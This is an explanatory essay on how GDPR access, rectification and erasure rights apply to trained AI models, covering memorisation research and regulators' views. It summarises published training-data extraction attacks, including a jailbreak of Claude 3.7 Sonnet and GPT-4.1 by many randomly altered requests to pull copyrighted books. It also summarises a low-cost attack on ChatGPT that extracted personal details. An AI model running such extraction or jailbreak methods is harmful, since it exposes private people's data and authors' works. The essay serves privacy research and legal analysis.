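# Data-protection rights and the weights of trained AI models

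## What the rights ask for and how a model is trained

Data-protection rights let people see, correct and delete the information that organisations hold about them. In Europe they come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That person is the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller. The data subject sends a request and the controller has to answer it.

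A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, consists of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the network does its task well. Unlike a file or database, it has no entries where a person can be looked up, but such networks can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) notes that lawyers disagree on whether the weights themselves count as personal data.

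### The articles

Article 15, the right of access, lets a person ask whether a controller is processing data about them. If so, they are entitled to a copy of the data, along with the purposes of the processing, the recipients, the planned storage period and whatever the controller knows about the source. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets them have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed, if need be by adding a statement.

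Article 17 gives a person the right to erasure only on one of six grounds, for instance that the controller no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn the consent the processing relied on, or that the processing was unlawful. Even then, the controller may keep data it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation, public health, legal claims, or archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair.

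The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) applies whether or not anyone complains. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance.

Article 19 also obliges the controller to tell each recipient of the data about any correction or deletion, unless this proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request, taking account of technology and cost. Articles 16 and 17(1), which contain the core duties to correct and erase, do not mention cost. This omission matters a good deal for a model that is expensive to retrain,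 but hardly at all for a database, where deleting a row costs almost nothing.

Articles 11 and 12(2) cover controllers who cannot tell whose data they have. Under Article 11, a controller whose purposes do not require it to identify anyone need not keep or collect extra information merely to comply with the regulation. If it can also demonstrate that it is unable to identify the person, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Under Article 12(2), the controller may refuse a request in these cases only if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the requester. *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the rule as a form of data minimisation, meant to stop the GDPR from becoming an excuse to collect more data.

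Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Models in the dark*, a survey of rectification and erasure in machine learning, that developers might use the same rule to avoid requests altogether by claiming they cannot identify anyone in their weights. They also describe Article 11 as prohibiting the collection of extra information to identify people, but under its text the controller only "shall not be obliged" to collect it. The wording also fits models poorly, since a developer may know who is asking but not where in the weights to look.

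The articles may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for access requests on grounds such as alleged abuse or presumed prior knowledge. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that their position keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position would still make unfounded or excessive access requests easier to refuse. The position would also require companies that find stray sensitive data, such as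 health data, to delete them or, where that is technically impossible, to keep them out of a model's outputs. None of this is law yet, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

### What a controller has to be able to do

Take a company that keeps its payroll in a table, with one row per employee giving years of work and salary in thousands of euros. Dora has worked there for four years and earns 80. The company can honour any request she makes under Articles 15 to 17, because five things are true of the table:

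1. The company holds something about her, namely a row.
2. It can find that row by searching for her name.
3. It can read the row out and send her a copy.
4. It can change or delete her row and leave everyone else's as it was.
5. It can check afterwards, by running the search again, that the change took effect.

Search engines, the subject of the best-known disputes over the "right to be forgotten", meet the same conditions. They keep an index that maps each term to the documents containing it, so an operator can remove a link from the results for a name. According to *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Google receives about 47,000 de-listing requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals.

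The GDPR does not set any of the five conditions as a requirement. It covers all automated processing, and whether the data belong to a filing system matters only for manual processing. A developer therefore cannot avoid the regulation just because a model has no rows. The assumptions are in the remedies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that Articles 5(1)(d) and 16 presuppose that someone can locate an error, correct it and thereby neutralise it. Grasshoff and colleagues identify a further assumption, that data are either deleted or not, with nothing in between.

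### How training works

Suppose the company wants a formula for estimating salary from years of work. Besides Dora, it has three employees, who have worked one, two and three years and earn 30, 40 and 50. The model is a straight line, salary = *a* + *b* × years, and its weights are *a* and *b*.

Training repeats a short loop, which Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, set out in general form. The model makes predictions for a small batch of examples. A loss function turns the gap between prediction and truth into a number. The computer then works out, for each weight, in which direction and how steeply the loss would change, averages this over the batch, and moves every weight a little the other way:

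new weights = old weights − η × (average slope of the loss over the batch)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

One training step can be worked out by hand. It starts from the line 20 + 10 × years, which fits the three colleagues exactly, and adds Dora to the data. The line predicts 60 for her, which is 20 too low. With half the squared gap as the loss, her loss falls at a rate of 20 as *a* increases and 20 × 4 = 80 as *b* increases, because *b* is multiplied by her four years. Averaged over the four people, these become 5 and 20. A learning rate of 0.01 then moves *a* from 20 to 20.05 and *b* from 10 to 10.2. The prediction for the colleague with one year of work, which had been exactly right at 30, rises to 30.25. After a few thousand steps, the weights settle at salary = 10 + 16 × years.

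| Years of work | Actual salary | Fit without Dora | Fit with Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| 4 (Dora) | 80 | 60 | 74 |

### Dora's salary in two numbers

Neither of the weights, 10 and 16, is Dora's salary. The line returns 74 for four years of work, which is not her salary either. An engineer who searched the weights for her record would find no record to print.

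Dora's salary can still be recovered. A line fitted this way always passes through the average of the data. The average time worked is 2.5 years, so the average salary is 10 + 16 × 2.5 = 50, and the four people earn 200 in total. Anyone who knows that Dora has worked for four years and that the other three earn 120 in total can subtract 120 from 200 to get her salary of 80.

Dora's salary can be recovered even without knowing her years of work. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) proved that for linear regression and several related models, someone who knows every record but one can recover the missing record exactly, without knowing any part of it. In the example, the colleagues' salaries differ from the fitted line by +4, −2 and −8. The differences in such a fit must sum to zero, so Dora's is +6. They must also sum to zero after each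 is multiplied by that person's years of work. The colleagues' products sum to 4 − 4 − 24 = −24, so Dora's must be 24, which means she has worked four years. The line gives 74 at four years, so her salary is 74 + 6 = 80.

What an outsider can learn about the payroll depends on what they already know. The weights 10 and 16 would fit four strangers earning 26, 42, 58 and 74 equally well, so somebody who knows none of the records cannot work out the payroll from the weights. But honouring a deletion request can expose the person who made it. An outsider might know only Dora's years of work but be able to query the line before and after the company removes her. They would see the estimate for four years drop from 74 to 60, which suggests that her true salary is above 74. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) tested an attack of this kind on linear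 regression models. With a well-chosen constant, the attack's error was around 70% lower than that of the better of the two models' own predictions.

Suppose that the 80 was a typing error and Dora really earns 60. She asks for rectification, and the company fits the line again. Both weights change, and so does the estimate for every colleague. The new line is 20 + 10 × years, which is also the line the company would get if it erased her data and fitted the line without her. Nobody can therefore tell from the two weights whether her data was included.

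Thudi and colleagues showed that this problem extends to neural networks. Each training step uses an average over a batch, so a different batch can produce nearly the same step. A developer can therefore write up a training history that omits a person's data and still ends at the existing weights. They concluded that weights cannot prove that a person's data was absent from training, and that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular deletion procedure. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, reports forged histories that match the real one to within about one part in a million.

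Researchers disagree about how easily such coincidences arise. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, data points that closely mimic another point's effect on training are vanishingly rare, and inferred that false claims of deletion can in principle be detected. In the payroll example, 60 is the only salary for Dora that leaves the line where it was. This rarity makes forgery harder, but it is less reassuring when the party claiming deletion also controls the training and can search for a match. The weights still do not provide a record of who was in the data.

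*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) draws a more radical conclusion, that people care much more about what a model produces than about whose data went into it. The example partly supports this, because if Dora earns 60, the line gives her salary correctly even when it was fitted without her record. But Article 15 entitles her to know whether the company is processing her data, and she cannot tell that from a correct output.

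### From a line to a large language model

A large language model is trained by the same loop of prediction, error and adjustment, but it has billions of weights instead of two, and it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The training text has no salary column, and Dora might appear on a staff page, in a news story and in a forum thread, under different spellings and alongside other people named Dora. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as her data before anyone examines the weights.

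The algebra that recovers a missing record from a line's single best fit does not work for a neural network, because training can produce many different sets of weights, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Balle and colleagues therefore trained a second network to take a model's weights as input and produce the missing record as output. It recovered recognisable training images from small image classifiers, including one with 55,000 weights, and the results were much better when the attacker knew the starting weights. The attacker also had to know every other training record, which Balle and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption, and nobody has that knowledge for a model trained on a large part of the web.

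A language model can, in one respect, reveal more about its training data than the line does. The line has only two weights and cannot bend to pass through Dora's 80, but a network with enough weights can fit some of its examples almost exactly. It may then repeat a passage to a user who knows nothing about the rest of the data. *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability* (2021) points out that weights cannot carry more information than it takes to write them down, so once the training records hold more than that, no one can uniquely recover the whole set. This limit does not guarantee that any particular person's record is safe from recovery.

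Language models also make statements about people that are not based on any record. The line gives a salary of 90 for an employee with five years of work, although the table contains no such employee, and any reader can see that this is an estimate. But a chatbot states a salary it has invented for Dora in the same tone as one it has memorised. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that a controller has to examine the model itself, because the training data do not show what the model has retained.

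The company can delete Dora's row and refit the line in a fraction of a second. For a large model, Grasshoff and colleagues find wide agreement that retraining from scratch on revised data comes closest to what the GDPR requires, but that it is very expensive. The developer cannot simply subtract the effect of her text either, because every later step of training started from weights that her text had already changed.

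## What it means for a model to memorise data

Every document used in training changes the weights a little, but a model can repeat only some of those documents afterwards. A model memorises data when it retains information specific to particular training examples, as opposed to general patterns such as grammar. Extraction means recovering that information, usually by querying the model. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorisation a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs. Only memorised text can be extracted, and a model may have memorised text that nobody has managed to extract. People who ask what a company holds about them are asking about memorisation, while the risk of strangers finding that information depends mostly on extraction.

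### Word-for-word extraction

The most common test takes a passage from the training data and cuts it in two. The tester gives the model the first part, the prefix, and has it continue by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or a piece of one). Writing *f* for this procedure, a passage with a prefix of *a* tokens and a continuation of *k* tokens counts as extractable if

*f*(first *a* tokens) = next *k* tokens, exactly

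Both parts are usually 50 tokens long, or about 37 words.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that someone can extract training text even without a passage to start from. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They then selected samples to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability compared with a second model. Of 1,800 samples chosen this way, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which that person had put online as contact details for a software project. Some of the extracted sequences occurred in only one training document.

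Many researchers had assumed that models trained on so much text could not memorise passages from it, because such models make almost as few errors on new text as on their training text. For GPT-2 the difference was about 10%. But that figure is an average, and a few hundred memorised passages hardly affect it.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models repeat more of their training text when the model is larger, when the text occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so each tenfold increase in one of these factors adds roughly the same amount of repeated text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported an attack on ChatGPT, a product with safeguards. Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 training examples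 word for word, including personal details of dozens of people.

### The chance of success over many attempts

Chatbots do not usually choose the most probable token every time. They draw at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. Let *q* be the chance that a single attempt produces the right continuation. It is the product of the chances of each token in turn:

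*q* = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token *k*)

Such products shrink quickly. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, *q* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

An attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The passage is extractable within *n* attempts with probability *p* if

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≥ *p*, or equivalently *n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

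Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an attacker wants a 90% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts, *n*, must then be at least log(0.1) / log(0.99) ≈ 229.1, so 230 attempts are enough. A hundred attempts would give only a 63% chance.

The older test can miss passages that are easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, a research model with 12 billion weights. For the first 36 tokens of the continuation, the correct token was the most probable one. The correct next token ranked second, so the older test chose the wrong token and scored the passage as a failure. With random drawing, the model produced the whole continuation in 16.2% of attempts.

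Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable values for *n* and *p*, because these depend on what is at stake. One success in several attempts may be harmless if the text is a stock phrase, but it may be all an attacker needs to get a phone number or a credit card number, since there are other ways to check which answer is right. The formula can also overstate the work needed to extract a passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a search through the most likely continuations that recovers some low-probability passages, with small differences in wording, using about as much computation as 20 samples. Commercial chatbots do not normally give users enough control to run this search.

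### Training with and without a record

The extraction tests examine a single finished model. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead measured how much a model's performance on an example depends on having trained on that example. For a training procedure *A*, a dataset *S* and an example *i*, the score is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = P(*A* trained on *S* gets *i* right) − P(*A* trained on *S* without *i* gets *i* right)

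The probabilities allow for chance in training, such as random starting weights.

The payroll line is a simple example. When it is fitted with Dora's record, its estimate of her salary of 80 is off by 6. Without her record, the estimate is off by 20, so including it reduces the error by 14. For the colleague with two years of work, including their record reduces the error only from about 2.9 to 2. Dora's record makes more difference because her salary does not fit the pattern set by the others.

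Retraining repeatedly for each example would take millions of runs on a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training many models on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, so each example was included for some models and left out for others. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that about 32% of its examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Many of these pictures were unusual or mislabelled, yet removing the whole 32% lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

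*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) had already proposed an explanation. Real datasets contain many rare cases, and a model may see only one example of each. To do well on these cases, the model has to memorise that example, and training cannot reliably distinguish a useful rare example from a mistake. If this is right, developers cannot remove memorisation without losing some accuracy, and people with unusual records are more likely than others to have their data memorised.

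Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same idea to text. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and measured the share of tokens the models predicted correctly. One article in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised this share by 65 percentage points. A news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two near-identical notices about stock options scored only about 0.036 each, because models trained without one notice had still been trained on many similar texts. Each model was trained on its data 60 times over, far more than is usual for large models, so scores for large models may differ in size.

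Repetition therefore makes a text easier to extract but lowers the counterfactual score of each copy. If Dora's phone number appears on fifty web pages, leaving one of them out of the training data will change almost nothing, even though the model may reproduce the number for anyone. A counterfactual test is useful to her only if it leaves out every page about her.

### How much fits in the weights

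Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits. A model that predicts a text well can help to compress it. They count as memorised only the saving beyond what a reference model achieves from general patterns:

memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

One study measured the upper limit on how much a model can memorise by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits in total. The models had the same design as GPT-2 and between 100,000 and 20 million weights. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

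At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. The training text takes up around 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times the model's capacity, so the model cannot hold most of it word for word.

Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in a similar test with random data. Applying any of these figures to a model with 8 billion weights also means extrapolating from much smaller models. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because even the complete file of weights, at 32 gigabytes, is about 200 times smaller than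 the training text.

Some tokens can take up far more of the model's capacity than the average of 0.002 bits. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, which is the capacity of nine or ten weights. A million such numbers would use about 0.1% of the 3.6 gigabytes, not counting the capacity needed to link each number to a name.

### Books in open and commercial models

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues show how much variation such averages can hide. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. They gave each model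 50 tokens from a book and calculated its chance of producing the next 50, starting a new test every ten characters. They counted a chance of at least 0.1% as extraction.

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised about 0.6% of sequences across Books3 but almost all of *1984*. For two books, the table gives the share of the text that lies within passages a model produces with at least the stated probability.

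| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% chance | *Harry Potter*, 50% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Books3 also contains *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. The two Llama models are about equally large, so size alone does not explain the results. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books are more likely to be memorised because other sources repeat parts of them, and chose half their sample partly with this in mind. They also recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run, starting from the book's first few words.

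Commercial chatbots add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from a book, asked the system to continue it, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers got past their safeguards (a "jailbreak") by sending many randomly altered versions of the first request. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, the researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Each figure is the best result for that system, and the settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems. For most other books, the researchers recovered 10% or less.

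Newer models have replaced all four, but memorisation persists. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

Further training can also make a chatbot output memorised text that it otherwise would not. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that after additional training on some books, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced parts of other books when prompted with plot summaries. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had the same effect, while training on simple made-up stories had little effect. Cooper disputes the paper's claim that a model can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. He objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs per excerpt, and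 that the summaries may contain phrases from the book. He accepts that the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, are real extraction.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

Cooper's complaint about plot summaries is one case of a general objection to extraction tests, which is that the prompt may reveal the text the tester is looking for. Any capable chatbot will repeat a sentence on request, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Even a prompt that gives only the start of a text may make the rest easy to guess. Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text does not prove memorisation, because a model that can add will complete a sum it has never seen.

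They trained models on growing amounts of real text, after carefully removing duplicates. As the amount of text grew, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it nearly equalled the share for passages the models had never seen. They attributed all the remaining successful extractions to general language ability.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that testers should use a control group. The tester runs the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and claims memorisation only for passages that score higher than the controls. If the prompt gives away the answer, it does so for both groups and creates no difference between them. They tried this with OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after. With continuations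 of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so guesswork could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 later ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.

The earlier study of Books3 also had controls. Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages from one of the test books, including verses from the King James Bible. Llama 3.1 70B's chance of reproducing any passage from a novel published in 2025, other than the copyright notice and popular quotations, was less than a trillionth of the cut-off for extraction. The 300 pages of *Harry Potter* that followed a prompt of a few words could not have come from the prompt.

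The objection therefore defeats many claims based on short matches, but not the results on long passages. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the supposedly unseen passages in the deduplicated data still included near-copies of training text. Even if the result is correct, it concerns averages for models of at most 1.5 billion weights trained on text without repeats, so it does not cover a passage that occurs hundreds of times in the training data of a much larger model.

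Comparison with a control group can also reveal memorisation that ordinary use would never bring to light. Cooper and colleagues used later books by the same authors as controls for books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but many of those passages are too unlikely to appear for anyone to extract them by sampling. At the highest threshold, a chance of 10⁻²¹, an attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need almost seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if it beats the controls and also appears within a realistic number of attempts. A passage that fails this test may still be in the weights in a form the prompt did not bring out.

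### From books to private people

A famous book is among the texts a model is most likely to memorise, because many copies and quotations of it are online. Most people's details appear on few pages, which makes them more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*. But a model can still memorise details that appear rarely, as GPT-2 did with contact details.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) tested 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). Given the text that preceded each item in its original document, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, while the smallest model tested, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7%. Larger models and longer training both raised the rate. These results are not comparable with the *Harry Potter* test, in which a larger Pythia model could reproduce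 almost none of the book, because a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens and an email address may be easy to guess from the name just before it. Someone who already has the preceding text may also have the page that contains the number.

Attackers can sometimes extract personal data from a model without having the original page. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) asked a Llama 3.2 model directly for people's details, and identified birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as especially prone to leak. All three are common in C4, a collection of web text that many developers use for training. Newer commercial models are not necessarily safer. *aiXamine* (2026) tested whether models would reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of messages from the collapsed energy company. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and several versions of Grok leaked far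 more addresses than the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the leakage increased when the prompt included five examples.

The objection about prompts is stronger for personal data than for books. Company email addresses tend to follow a pattern, so a model given a few examples can construct an address it has never seen. The 50-token standard doesn't help, because personal facts are rarely that long. The strength of the evidence depends on how easy the fact is to guess. A guess at someone's birthday, without the year, will be right about once in 365 tries, so a model asked about thousands of strangers will get several right by luck. A correct ten-digit phone number is much stronger evidence of memorisation, provided that the prompt contains no part of it. A tester could estimate the effect of luck by asking the same questions about people who do not appear in the training data, but it is hard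 to be sure that anyone with an online presence is absent from it.

The book experiments also test for wording, whereas the GDPR protects information however it is phrased. A model might state Dora's salary correctly in a sentence that isn't in its training data, and a word-for-word test would miss it. A counterfactual test could detect this by scoring answers to questions about her salary instead of next-token predictions, but this would require training more models without her data.

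## When a model legally contains personal data

Extraction tests can show that a model has memorised someone's phone number, but this does not settle whether the weights are legally personal data. If the weights are personal data, storing, copying or selling them is processing under the GDPR, and people can request access, correction and erasure for the model itself. If they are not, requests can cover only the training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs.

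Legally, information is personal data if it relates to a living person and someone can identify that person. Under Recital 26, a passage in the GDPR's preamble, a person counts as identifiable only by means "reasonably likely to be used", judged by factors such as cost, time and available technology. Information that does not meet both conditions is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

### The Hamburg authority's argument

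The best-known case for treating language models as free of personal data is HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority. The argument has four steps:

1. A language model does not store text. Software first splits the text into tokens, so that "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", fragments that also occur in unrelated words.
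2. The weights capture how tokens tend to follow one another. That "ller" often comes after "Mü" is a fact about German and not about any particular Mia Müller.
3. In the cases that the EU Court of Justice had decided, information related to a person because it served to pick out or describe that person or their property. Examples are IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Tokens and weights have no such function.
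4. The weights therefore do not relate to anyone, and it makes no difference what means of identification a company has.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded that merely storing a model is not processing, and that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. On this view, if a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, that person could ask the company running it to correct the output, but could make no demands about the model's weights.

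The point about tokens is true but proves little, because an ordinary text file also stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers, each standing for a letter that occurs in thousands of other names. The relevant question is whether someone can extract the name and the facts attached to it. HmbBfDI anticipated and rejected a comparison with encrypted files, because a key restores an encrypted text completely, while no key restores a model's training data. This is right about the training data as a whole, which is far larger than the model. But the GDPR protects single pieces of information, and GPT-2 returned one person's name, address and phone number intact.

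The claim that weights contain only general patterns fails for the same reason. It is true of most of what a model learns, but memorised passages are by definition exceptions. If a model reliably produces one phone number after one name, its weights reflect something more specific than a general pattern such as German spelling.

HmbBfDI also argued that extraction attacks are not a means reasonably likely to be used, because they would be either disproportionately difficult or illegal. In its view, attackers need expertise, and they can confirm that a model's output matches the training data only by comparing the two, but developers rarely publish that data in full. Even a match may be a coincidence. Getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime under German law. HmbBfDI added that the $200 figure for the attack on ChatGPT leaves out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes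 of text against which they checked the results.

Coincidence is a problem, but testers can measure it with a control group. The argument about confirmation is stronger for prose than for contact details, because anyone can check a phone number by dialling it.

In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, Pesch (2025), a law professor at Erlangen, argues that publicly available general-purpose language models are personal data, because researchers have extracted training data from all the important ones and keep looking for more. Users can sometimes do the same with a prompt as simple as "Who is ...". She accepts that a model with some extractable data could still be anonymous if identifying people were unlikely enough in practice, but thinks public chatbots don't meet that condition.

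*Language models with and without personal data*, a blog post by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between these views. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that identifies someone depends on the application. On this view, the same weights could count as personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices.

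Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) later expressly abandoned its view at a court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training. In its *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), the authority describes the change more mildly, saying that a European opinion has replaced the Hamburg theses and that it concentrates its inspections on the safeguards around a model.

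### The European opinion

That opinion came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Ireland's authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such models are not always anonymous and leaves authorities to decide case by case.

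The EDPB's reasoning differs from Hamburg's at the third step. Information can relate to a person regardless of how it is encoded, even if revealing the connection takes software. Training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects that differ from the original text but retain its information. Whether anyone can recover that information is a factual question whose answer varies between models.

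A model whose purpose is to supply information about people in its training data can never be anonymous. The EDPB's examples include a model trained on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting training data about a person directly from it is insignificant, and so is the chance of someone obtaining such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

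Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", so a single extractable phone number can bring a whole model under the GDPR. The EDPB does not say that large language models fail this test, but researchers have recovered contact details from them so often that it is hard to see how one trained on unfiltered web text could pass.

The developer bears the burden of proof. Authorities should look at where the training data came from, how the developer filtered it, whether the training method limits memorisation and how well the model resisted attacks. They may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one open to everybody. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. If the documentation does not convince an authority that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

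One sentence in the EDPB's opinion goes further than the rest, saying that an authority should check that "any output produced when querying the model does not relate to" people in the training data. Read literally, the sentence would cover even a lucky guess about Dora that the model could have made without her record. The EDPB drew a finer distinction in 2026.

### The French procedure and the Californian definition

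France's data-protection authority, CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure for developers. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) starts with signs that a model may contain personal data, including names or exact addresses in the training data, rare or duplicated records, a large number of weights relative to the data, and published attacks on similar models. A single sign can make attack tests necessary, and the absence of all of them does not rule out personal data in the model. CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need testing.

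Most of these signs agree with the research on memorisation, but the number of weights relative to the data is a poor guide for language models. They have few weights for the amount of text they train on, yet some have memorised entire books.

The tests begin with simple queries and become harder. CNIL gives the example of a hospital that takes a language model trained on public text and trains it further on medical reports, after replacing the patients' names. Simple queries recover personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop testing there, provided it assumes that the reports are as easy to extract as the public text, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the patients are. The GDPR applies either way, and further tests affect only how much protection the model needs.

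A company may also build a protected system around a model that is not anonymous. If users cannot access the weights, and tests show that nobody is reasonably likely to extract personal data through the system, using the system may fall outside the GDPR. For users, this resembles the Hamburg result, but it depends on evidence about the particular system, and the supplier of the underlying model still has obligations under the GDPR.

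A developer can wrongly classify a model as anonymous. If someone later extracts personal data from it, the developer has to consider whether this is a data breach that it must report within 72 hours. CNIL may even require it to retrain or withdraw the model. The developer is not necessarily at fault if it analyzed the model carefully and the data was extracted through a new attack that it could not have foreseen.

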